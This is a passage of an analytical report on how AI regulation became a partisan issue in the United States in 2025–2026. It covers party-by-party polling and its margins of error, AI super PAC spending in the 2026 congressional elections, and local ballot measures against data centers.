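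When Pew asked again in June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% a year earlier. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the answers down by age and reports that, for the first time, most adults under 30 were more concerned than excited. It gives no figures by party, so Republicans and Democrats could have moved in opposite directions while the national figure stayed steady.

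Other pollsters found wide party gaps in 2026. In March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults. In a poll on September 18–21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

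Pew and Quinnipiac measured different things, so their polls are not good evidence that the parties split suddenly after June 2025. Someone who is mildly uneasy about AI and not at all excited by it would tell Pew "more concerned than excited" and tell Quinnipiac "somewhat concerned." Adding the "somewhat concerned" to Quinnipiac's figures brings the totals to 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. Much of the difference between the parties is therefore in how strongly people worry.

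The divide between Democratic and Republican voters probably doesn't come from one party knowing the technology better. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 16% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans used AI almost every day, while 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans never used it.

The environment is a more familiar partisan subject, but AI's environmental impact divided people less by party in 2025 than that of any other industry in a poll by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) and AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. The partisan gap in concern was 13 points, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*. Their next poll found that overall concern had grown over the year, PBS News reported in *The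 one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

### Pace, control and the margin of error

AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, and found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also reports that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. The parties largely agreed about protecting workers and promoting innovation too, but agreed less about environmental harm and competition with other countries.

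The same people answered all these questions, so differences between pollsters can't explain the contrast. A likelier reason is that "too quickly" is a judgment on how things are going, so a Republican who says it is criticizing something Trump has encouraged. Republicans can share the goal of keeping AI under human control without criticizing him.

A gap of 22 points is far too large to be due to chance in who answered the poll. AP-NORC's margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 points, which means that if it repeated the poll many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 2.9 points of the figure it would get by interviewing every adult. The margin for each party is larger because each party makes up only part of the sample. For a smaller poll in July, with an overall margin of 3.7 points, AP-NORC (2026) gave margins of 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans.

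September's overall margin was 78% of July's (2.9 ÷ 3.7). If the mix of parties was similar, the September margins were about 4.2 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans. Errors in the two groups are independent and sometimes partly cancel out, so the margin of the gap is less than their sum:

√(4.2² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.3 points

The real gap was therefore probably between 16 and 28 points. If the measured gap had been 1 point, the range would have run from 5 points more worry among Republicans to 7 points more among Democrats, and it would have been unclear which party was more worried.

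Changes in the gap are even harder to detect, because each poll has its own error. Between two polls like this one, the margin of error on the change is √(6.3² + 6.3²), or about 9 points, so the measured gap could grow from 5 points to 12 without any real change among voters. These margins cover only random sampling error, and a badly worded question or an unusual set of volunteers can add more.

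### Which rules voters want

Universities, news organizations and at least one group that campaigns for AI rules have polled the public about them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026 (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*). Vanderbilt University surveyed 1,032 adults on February 20–23 (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*). For Fox News, a Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly interviewed 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18 (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

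The AI Policy Institute campaigns as well as polls. Its release *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* quotes an official of the AI Policy Network, who refers to "our polling" and says, "that's why we need AI legislation now." For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11 through online panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, whereas Pew and AP-NORC recruit people at random. But the institute made agreement harder by presenting most policies alongside the strongest objection to them. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* listed several of the results by party.

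| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Fox News, from Balara | Protecting the public comes before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Fox News, from Balara | The US should coordinate with other countries on AI rules | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
| Vanderbilt, from Axios | Favor regulating AI | 56% | 61% | −5 |
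| AI Policy Institute, from Tech.co | AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| AI Policy Institute, from Tech.co | Companies must test AI for safety before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| AI Policy Institute | Favor export controls on AI software and hardware | 61% | 72% | −11 |

A negative gap means more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer. The margin of error on a party gap is roughly six to nine points in polls of this size, so Vanderbilt's 5-point gap doesn't show that Republicans want regulation more. The small Democratic leads on the off switch and on protecting the public could also be due to chance.

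The gap in Annenberg's poll is much too large for that. But Annenberg asked about the government's record, and a Republican who wants companies to test their models may still think the Trump administration has regulated about the right amount. Even so, 53% of Republicans said it had done too little.

The parties also disagree about how to deal with other countries. Democrats are more supportive of international coordination, while Republicans prefer to keep other countries from getting American technology. A law on domestic testing and incident reporting avoids most of that disagreement, unlike one that relies on a treaty.

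The institute's campaigning is a reason for caution, but a pollster that doesn't campaign on the issue found even broader support. In late September, 86% of adults favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Opposition that small cannot include a majority of either party.

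### Agreement that rarely decides votes

Many people who want these rules, and even many who expect a catastrophe, don't rank AI among their top concerns. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI would likely make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

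After losing his race for Congress, Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future had attacked, launched an organization that commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters in September. The result was similar. Voters in both parties thought the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future, but they ranked AI last among 13 issues, according to Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*. The low ranking is more believable because the organization had good reason to want a higher one.

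Some poll questions make AI sound much more important to voters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% of respondents preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. It is easy to agree that a candidate should have a plan, and this plan included protecting jobs. Neither figure shows that many people would cross party lines over AI.

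### Trust in government and party leaders

The clearest change by party is in confidence that the government can regulate AI. Pew Research Center asked the same questions in 2024 and on February 17–23, 2026, when it surveyed 5,119 adults. The figures below, from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, show the shares with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
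|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| | 2026 | 67% | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| | 2026 | 59% | 65% | 53% | 12 |

The party gap in confidence in the government moved 29 points and changed direction. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) stresses that skepticism of the government is common in both parties, and majorities of both lack confidence in it. Opinion about companies sorted by party, with a 12-point gap opening while the national figure stayed at 59%.

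Republican confidence in the government doesn't mean enthusiasm for Trump's AI policy. In AP-NORC's September survey, 31% of adults approved of how he was dealing with AI. *Trump and AI*, a one-page summary of an online poll on September 15–16, 2026, reports that 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of him on AI. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president. The summary doesn't name its pollster, so it deserves less weight.

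Another 42% of those Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of Trump's AI policy. 73% of Republicans said their own priority was safety over innovation, close to the Democrats' 80%, but only 28% thought safety was Trump's priority too. It seems many Republican voters either hadn't formed a view of Trump's policy or disagreed with part of it. His influence could therefore grow if they start paying more attention to what he says about AI.

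People divide by party much more readily when a question mentions Trump. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on each of eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. Annenberg emphasizes that this was the narrowest gap of the eight, but it was still 65 points. It looks narrow only in comparison with highly partisan issues such as immigration, inflation and the economy, where the gap was 75 or 76 points.

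Voters don't clearly favor either party on AI. In a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans led Democrats 42% to 40% on which party voters trusted more with AI, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans were ahead. They led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found that 42% of voters thought Democrats would do a better job on AI, while 29% chose Republicans.

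Other polls give mixed results. Fox News found Democrats ahead by 51% to 46% in April 2026, a difference within its margin of error. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage in September. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. This may help explain why the leads vary so much, since many people who name a party in other polls may not really trust it on AI.

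### Opinions of the companies

OpenAI's reputation has become more partisan, while Anthropic's is almost the same in both parties. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the most visible companies in America. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. These gaps are points on a reputation scale, not percentages of people, so they can't be compared directly with the gaps in other polls.

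Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic differed by only 1 point in 2026, and the company ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. The small gap is surprising because Anthropic spent part of the year in a public dispute with the Trump administration. It had refused to remove safeguards that stop the military and other agencies from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republican voters took their view of AI companies directly from the White House, they should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did.

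One explanation is that many people know little about Anthropic. Gottfried and colleagues report that 44% of adults told Pew in February that they used ChatGPT, while 6% said they used Anthropic's Claude. Republicans may still come to dislike the company as they learn more about its politics. So far, though, Public First's association with Anthropic doesn't seem to hurt it much with Republican voters.

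Neither company has much general goodwill either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Why different polls don't make a trend

Polls differ widely on how many Americans fear that AI will destroy humanity. In April 2025, 56% worried that AI would threaten humanity's future, and apprehension was similar in both parties, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, a Cobb County Courier article by the academics who ran the survey. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Between those two polls, one by The Argument found that 27% thought extinction likely.

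Fear didn't halve and then nearly triple. People can be concerned about something that could happen while thinking it unlikely, so Quinnipiac's question should produce a much higher figure than The Argument's. Putting the 56% and the 73% on one graph would show a dramatic rise, at least part of which would come from the wording.

On May 9–11, 2026, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast, a gap of 9 points. In September, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points, almost entirely because fewer Republicans gave that answer. Trump had attacked AI "doomers" that month, but the difference between the two polls does not show that he changed Republicans' minds.

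He may have done so, but the two polls can't show it. In YouGov's poll, "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" added up to 100%, but when Pew asked about pace in February, 16% weren't sure. If more Republicans than Democrats are unsure, a pollster who makes it easier to say so will find a wider gap, even if nobody has changed their mind.

The answers a poll offers can reverse what a party seems to want. When Fox News asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, about 60% of Republicans preferred acting independently. In an earlier poll, in 2025, Gallup asked whether the country should develop AI with a broad coalition of allies, a small group of close allies, or no partners. Only 19% of Republicans chose no partners. Some of the difference comes from asking about development instead of regulation, but many Republicans who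 reject coordinating with "other countries" may be willing to work with a few close allies.

### What the timing shows about the super PACs

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, seven months after Trump returned to office. A useful test needs a question that the same pollster asked in the same words before and after the launch, with answers broken down by party.

Pew's confidence questions come closest, but they were first asked in 2024, so Trump's return and the launch of the super PACs both happened between the two surveys. Another Pew survey, conducted between those events in March 2025, helps to separate their effects. It asked 3,605 adults how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans had a lot or some trust, compared with 36% of Democrats.

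Because the wording was different, we can compare the direction of this gap with the gaps in 2024 and 2026, but not its size. Republicans had already become the more trusting party five months before Leading the Future launched, probably because their party now ran the government. The change in worry also came too early for the super PACs to have caused it, and some of it may have come before Trump's return.

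The timing is less helpful for opinions of companies. On both Pew's question and the Axios Harris scores, the parties were level in 2024 and clearly apart in 2026, but there is no data in between to show when they separated. Axios links the change to the new administration and faster progress in AI, and suggests that Trump's embrace of the technology may have reassured Republicans. That is plausible, but OpenAI's president was funding Leading the Future during the same period, and the company's critics had publicized it.

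Public demand for AI regulation didn't fall, which suggests that the industry hadn't persuaded the public as a whole. In April 2025, 69% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and in March 2026, 74% did, though a rise of 5 points could be partly chance. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, which is too large a rise to be chance, and it was still 53% in September. The industry's advertising may have kept these figures from rising further.

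None of this rules out an effect on Republicans alone, especially late in the campaign. In September 2026, AI companies issued warnings, Trump attacked the people who took those warnings seriously, and campaigns and super PACs ran a large number of election ads. AP-NORC interviewed people at the end of that month, so the 22-point gap it found could reflect any of these events. Most of the super PACs' ads didn't mention AI, so Trump seems more likely than the ads to have influenced what Republicans thought of the pace of AI.

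A better test would compare districts where the super PACs advertised heavily with similar districts where they didn't advertise. The AI Policy Institute polled 2,830 likely voters in a set of competitive House districts in January 2026, before most of the advertising, and someone could ask the same questions there again. If the party gap had grown more where the ads ran, the super PACs would be a likelier cause than Trump's statements, which reached both kinds of district. The comparison would still miss the effect of national news coverage of the spending, which voters everywhere could see.

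## What the super PAC contests of 2026 showed

AI super PACs spent more than $70 million on the 2026 elections for Congress. Most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost, whichever side of the AI fight the money came from, but so did many other Republicans. A Democratic primary in Manhattan that June is better evidence of what happens when the industry attacks a candidate.

### The New York primary

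In November 2025, the super PAC network Leading the Future pledged to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, was running in the Democratic primary to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler in the 12th District. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that the network described its attack as payback for his work on the RAISE Act. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that the network also meant the attack as a warning to anyone else who might lead a push for AI rules without consulting the industry.

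The network spent just over $8 million against Bores. Politico reported in June that rival super PACs had spent more than $18 million on ads for him, including about $12 million from Public First. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a later figure of about $15 million for Public First. Bores therefore seems to have had more than twice as much outside money behind him as against him. The sums on each side were about equal when the $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, in support of Bores's main opponent, Assemblymember Micah Lasher, is included.

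The first attack ad was about the RAISE Act. Later ones attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the immigration authorities, and made no argument about AI. This was shrewd in a Manhattan Democratic primary, where a link to immigration enforcement hurts a candidate far more than supporting an AI safety law does. A voter could turn against Bores over Palantir without changing their mind about AI, and choose Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also wanted a moratorium on new data centers.

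By early March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $600,000 supporting him. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that each side then produced a poll to show that its ads were working. The campaign of George Conway, a lawyer who was also running, produced a third poll.

| Poll paid for by | Bores | Lasher | Jack Schlossberg | Conway |
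|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Conway's campaign | 11% | not reported | 25% | not reported |

Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came a close second, and Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. Lasher led in none of the polls, although he was already the clear favorite in prediction markets. In Leading the Future's poll, the four candidates totaled only 53%, so nearly half of respondents were undecided or preferred someone else. Many voters barely know the candidates at that stage, and neither network's poll could measure the effect of its ads.

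### How each side read the result

Leading the Future had achieved its aim, but its election-night statement didn't mention Bores and referred to "strong and smart guardrails" on AI. Someone familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought one could reasonably argue that the network should have supported Bores, since Lasher might do the industry more harm.

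Brad Carson of Public First called the loss "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory." Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash then carried him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Bores said the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI," according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis for The Intercept. Kovacevich dismissed these claims, telling Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."

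Calvin is probably right that the attack made Bores better known. It also drew money to his side, and nobody can separate the effect of the attack from the effect of more than $18 million in ads supporting him. The distinction may not matter much to Leading the Future. If attacking a candidate prompts richer opponents to defend the candidate, the attack is a bad investment, whatever voters think of it.

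Few candidates could count on a defense of that size, and Public First couldn't have mounted one in ten districts at once. The two networks spent $50.7 million on all the year's primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores, according to Sledge. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that he saw no similar battle coming. The New York result could encourage a state legislator who wants to write an AI safety law, because Bores nearly won and the man who beat him had supported the same law. It could also discourage one, because Bores spent months under attack and lost.

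In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies on both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," and promised to protect children, jobs and the environment. Rogelberg writes that Lasher then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. The industry's money may have helped decide who won, but the district was going to send a supporter of AI regulation to Congress either way.

Kovacevich also thinks investors created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, and doubts they would have done so otherwise. That fits Anton Leicht's fear that safety campaigners provoke their own opposition. But Kovacevich speaks for a technology trade group, and investors who wanted light rules had their own reasons to organize once states began to pass laws.

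### What a primary can't show

New York lets only registered Democrats vote in a Democratic primary. The candidates were all Democrats too, so voters couldn't use party labels to choose between them and didn't have to weigh AI against party loyalty. The two leading candidates had both backed the RAISE Act, so even a voter who cared only about AI safety had to look for smaller differences.

Ads matter more in a primary because voters can't rely on party labels to choose between candidates. That makes primaries useful for studying what money can do, but poorly suited to studying partisan sorting. If the ads about Palantir contained a party cue, it was that Bores wasn't a good enough Democrat. They gave Democrats no reason to connect AI safety with Republicans or with the other side of any familiar argument.

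A Republican contest in Utah came closer to testing whether voters follow their party's leaders on AI. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a state legislator, to drop his AI transparency bill. He refused, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June, Axios reported. Republican voters there were willing to choose a candidate who had defied the White House on AI, but this was a single local race, and many of them may not have known about the dispute. The same day, Representative Blake Moore of Utah, who hadn't opposed a huge proposed data center, beat a Republican challenger who had made Moore's position on the project a central issue.

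### What the totals count

Estimates of how much AI groups spent in 2026 range from under $30 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. Some count only independent expenditures, the legal term for money that super PACs spend without coordinating with candidates.

| Source | What the figure covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker, from Gage | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs in federal filings up to November 6 | $72.3 million |
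| Tech Influence Watch, from Stan | AI super PACs' spending across 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* | Pro-AI groups' direct spending on candidates, as of late October | over $29 million |
| White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* | Crypto and AI spending combined | $250 million |

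The total from Tech Influence Watch, which the writer Molly White runs, differs from Transformer's by about $7 million, probably because the two trackers use different rules for which groups and payments to count. Their figures also differ for single races. For the Senate race in South Carolina, White counts nearly $4.1 million, while Gage gives $3.2 million from Transformer's tracker and $4.8 million from press reports. None of these totals includes state elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes how those races attracted AI money from both sides. Rouhandeh's figure also excludes nonprofits that don't disclose their donors.

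The groups that wanted stronger rules outspent the industry's side, accounting for $44.4 million of the $72.3 million in Transformer's count. They did so even though the industry's side had far more cash. At the end of June, Leading the Future held $31.5 million, while Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million between them, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. But Public First's super PACs could also draw on its nonprofit, which had given nearly $10 million to the Democratic super PAC in the previous three months.

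Rouhandeh found that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans, about 63% of the total, and $11 million on Democrats. Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from them. Groups skeptical of AI aimed their attacks mostly at Republicans, spending $9 million against them and less than $1 million against Democrats. If voters learned from attack ads which party was too close to the AI industry, they would mostly have learned from the industry's critics that it was the Republicans.

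### A quiet general election

After New York, the networks largely stayed out of the contests that would decide control of Congress. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan reported that Leading the Future went on to spend about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

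Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers and AI systems that nobody had asked for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have lost faith in the method too, saying in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the network may also have had ordinary reasons to save its money. Gage reports that the network says it is planning for several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares." Donating to a certain winner can also buy a future lawmaker's goodwill for less than a close race would cost.

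South Carolina was the big exception. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname shows how a candidate can use the industry's support for an opponent against that opponent, but it is unclear whether it won Andrews any votes. The Republican senator Roger Marshall also lost in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000 on his behalf, according to White. A Democratic wave strong enough to carry Kansas could have carried South Carolina even if data centers had not been an issue.

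The Kansas money paid for an unusually partisan ad. In it, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group, praised AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit." The ad presented AI regulation to Republicans as a Democratic cause. If such ads had been common, there would be much stronger support for the view that industry money pushes the parties to opposite sides on AI. But this one was part of a very small ad purchase, and the candidate it supported lost.

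### Party mattered more than AI money

Hashim describes the result as the Democrats' best since Watergate by some metrics. They flipped more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in states they had long considered out of reach. Almost any group that supported Republicans in close races was going to look unsuccessful.

Gage and White name 17 general election candidates who had support from three of the AI groups, excluding most of those in safe seats. The candidates' party explains nearly all the results.

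| Group | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Alliance for a Better Future | None | 0 of 4 won |

All five Democrats won, and 11 of the 12 Republicans lost. Party alone would have predicted 16 of the 17 results, and it was a much better guide than which side of the AI fight had backed the candidate. Public First did better than its rivals overall mainly because it supported more of the Democrats.

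In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. A partisan split over AI would have produced the reverse. A voter who judged from the networks' spending which party favored AI safeguards would have reached the opposite conclusion in Colorado's 8th District, where Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel.

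Public First's other losing Republicans were Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas and Rhett Marques in Alabama. De La Cruz was one of only two candidates nationwide to get more than $1 million in support from groups skeptical of AI. Marques won his primary with $960,000 in support from Public First, then lost to a Democrat in November even though the state had redrawn the district to favor Republicans. The network's one Republican winner in this group was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, but his opponent also faced $13.5 million in crypto spending, so it is hard to credit AI safety with much of his win.

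Mike Rogers, who had called for AI development to slow down, lost the Senate race in Michigan despite about $1 million in support from Alliance for a Better Future. None of these defeats shows that Republican voters punish candidates who want AI safeguards, since Republicans who wanted no safeguards at all faced just as difficult an election that year. But the losses do mean that fewer Republicans in the new Congress will have any tie to the safety side.

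Some Democrats who had written AI laws did well. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's first bill on advanced AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, won a House seat with Public First's support. Wiener is one of the two legislators best known for writing state AI safety bills. The other came second in his primary.

### Why win rates mislead

In the summer, both networks had excellent records. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to the CNBC article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. Two groups with opposing aims can both win nearly every time if they mostly choose candidates who would have won anyway.

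The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, shows how far this can distort a record. It claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were really competitive. Combining the two groups gives:

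(74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) = 84 ÷ 92 ≈ 91%

In the competitive races alone, the win rate was 10 of 18, or about 56%, which is close to a coin toss. Fairshake could have raised its overall rate further by giving small sums to another hundred certain winners, without changing the result of any election.

On the other side, Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, and all of them lost. Gage calls this 11 for 11 but warns that most were Republicans in a year when the country swung to the Democrats. The count also covers only ten different people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. The national swing can't easily explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, although he may have had problems unrelated to AI.

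A fairer measure would compare each candidate with others from the same party on the same ballot. If Graham ran well behind other Republicans in South Carolina, the industry's support or the nickname may have hurt her. If she did about as well as them, the $4.8 million probably made little difference.

### How much AI mattered to voters

According to Gage, 56% of respondents in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers were a major or crucial influence on their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) went further, reporting that most voters considered data centers a top issue. This seems like a large change from earlier polls, which ranked AI near the bottom of voters' concerns.

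Most of the difference comes from how the question is asked, since a voter can call any number of issues a major factor. An October New York Times/Siena poll asked people to name, in their own words, the single most important issue for their vote. Fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centers, while 22% said the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which collected these figures, concluded that AI mattered mostly by adding to worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption. It also pointed out that a small group of single-issue voters can swing an election, as has happened with guns and abortion.

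Another problem with NBC's question is that it combined AI and data centers. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe and someone who fears a higher electricity bill would both have said yes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) looked at data centers separately and found that they were also a major factor for over half of voters. Large majorities opposed having one in their community.

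CBS found that most of these opponents voted for Democrats and concluded that the issue had helped the party. It may have, but when a large majority of voters share an opinion and Democrats win easily, most people with that opinion will have voted Democratic even if the issue changed nobody's vote. Most Republicans in the same exit poll didn't want a data center nearby either, and they overwhelmingly voted Republican anyway, so agreeing with Democrats on this issue wasn't a reason for them to switch parties.

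Candidates evidently thought the subject could win votes. Hashim and colleagues reported that AI and technology ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' ad spending, just ahead of crime. The committee that runs Democrats' House campaigns mentioned AI and data centers in its public guidance for friendly super PACs in almost half of the key battleground races. It mainly criticized Republicans for supporting tax breaks for data center developers. One ad in Montana, about catastrophic risk, showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

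### The data center ballot measures

Local voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centers in November 2026, and 40 went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. By Gage's count, the measures were spread across ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio. Some imposed a ban or a moratorium, while others set conditions. According to reporting that Merchant quotes, Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating limits on large technology companies that seek tax breaks.

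A score of 40 to 1 is much stronger evidence of public anger than any super PAC's win rate, because these votes were directly about the industry and a Republican could oppose a data center without supporting a Democrat. But the votes don't represent the whole country. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot in places where people have already organized against a project, not in towns that are content with their data centers.

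The campaigns were mostly about the local effects of data centers. Critics said the centers were noisy, lowered property values, used too much energy and water, and raised utility bills, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. A city can fix all of these problems, or send a center elsewhere, without making any AI model safer. The companies could also satisfy most of these critics by paying for their own power and water, and then train the same models.

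Some of the anger is about more than land and electricity. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers "a convenient proxy" for larger debates, and connects the opposition to inequality and to billionaires' closeness to political leaders. Most people can't vote on how OpenAI tests a model, but they can vote on a nearby data center. Some of them probably used that vote to express a general distrust of AI, though the ballot measures can't show how many.

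Bores and Lasher show why it matters to keep AI safety separate from data centers. Both supported the RAISE Act, but only Lasher wanted a data center moratorium. If voters merge the two issues, AI safety could gain a large and angry constituency. It could also become associated with whichever party voters associate with data centers, and Democrats have begun to claim that issue. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

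After the election, the advocacy group Climate Power said a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). This would be a clear sign of issue ownership, though Climate Power has an interest in telling Democrats that the subject helps them. Republicans were also still contesting the issue in the last weeks of the campaign, when a super PAC backed by Trump was attacking Democrats for their own ties to data centers.

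## How lawmakers and party leaders have divided

The deepest split among officials over AI regulation since 2025 has been within the Republican Party. President Trump and House Republican leaders have tried to stop states from regulating AI, while Republican senators, governors and state legislators have repeatedly resisted. Democrats support regulation more consistently, though some want companies to disclose risks and others want to ban the most powerful systems. Members of the two parties still write AI bills together, but they often want different things from them.

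### How a new issue becomes partisan

When AI bills first reached state legislatures, most lawmakers had no party position to follow. Jacobson and colleagues used hearings, testimony and votes to track four AI regulations in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022, and identified four triggers for lawmakers dividing by party.

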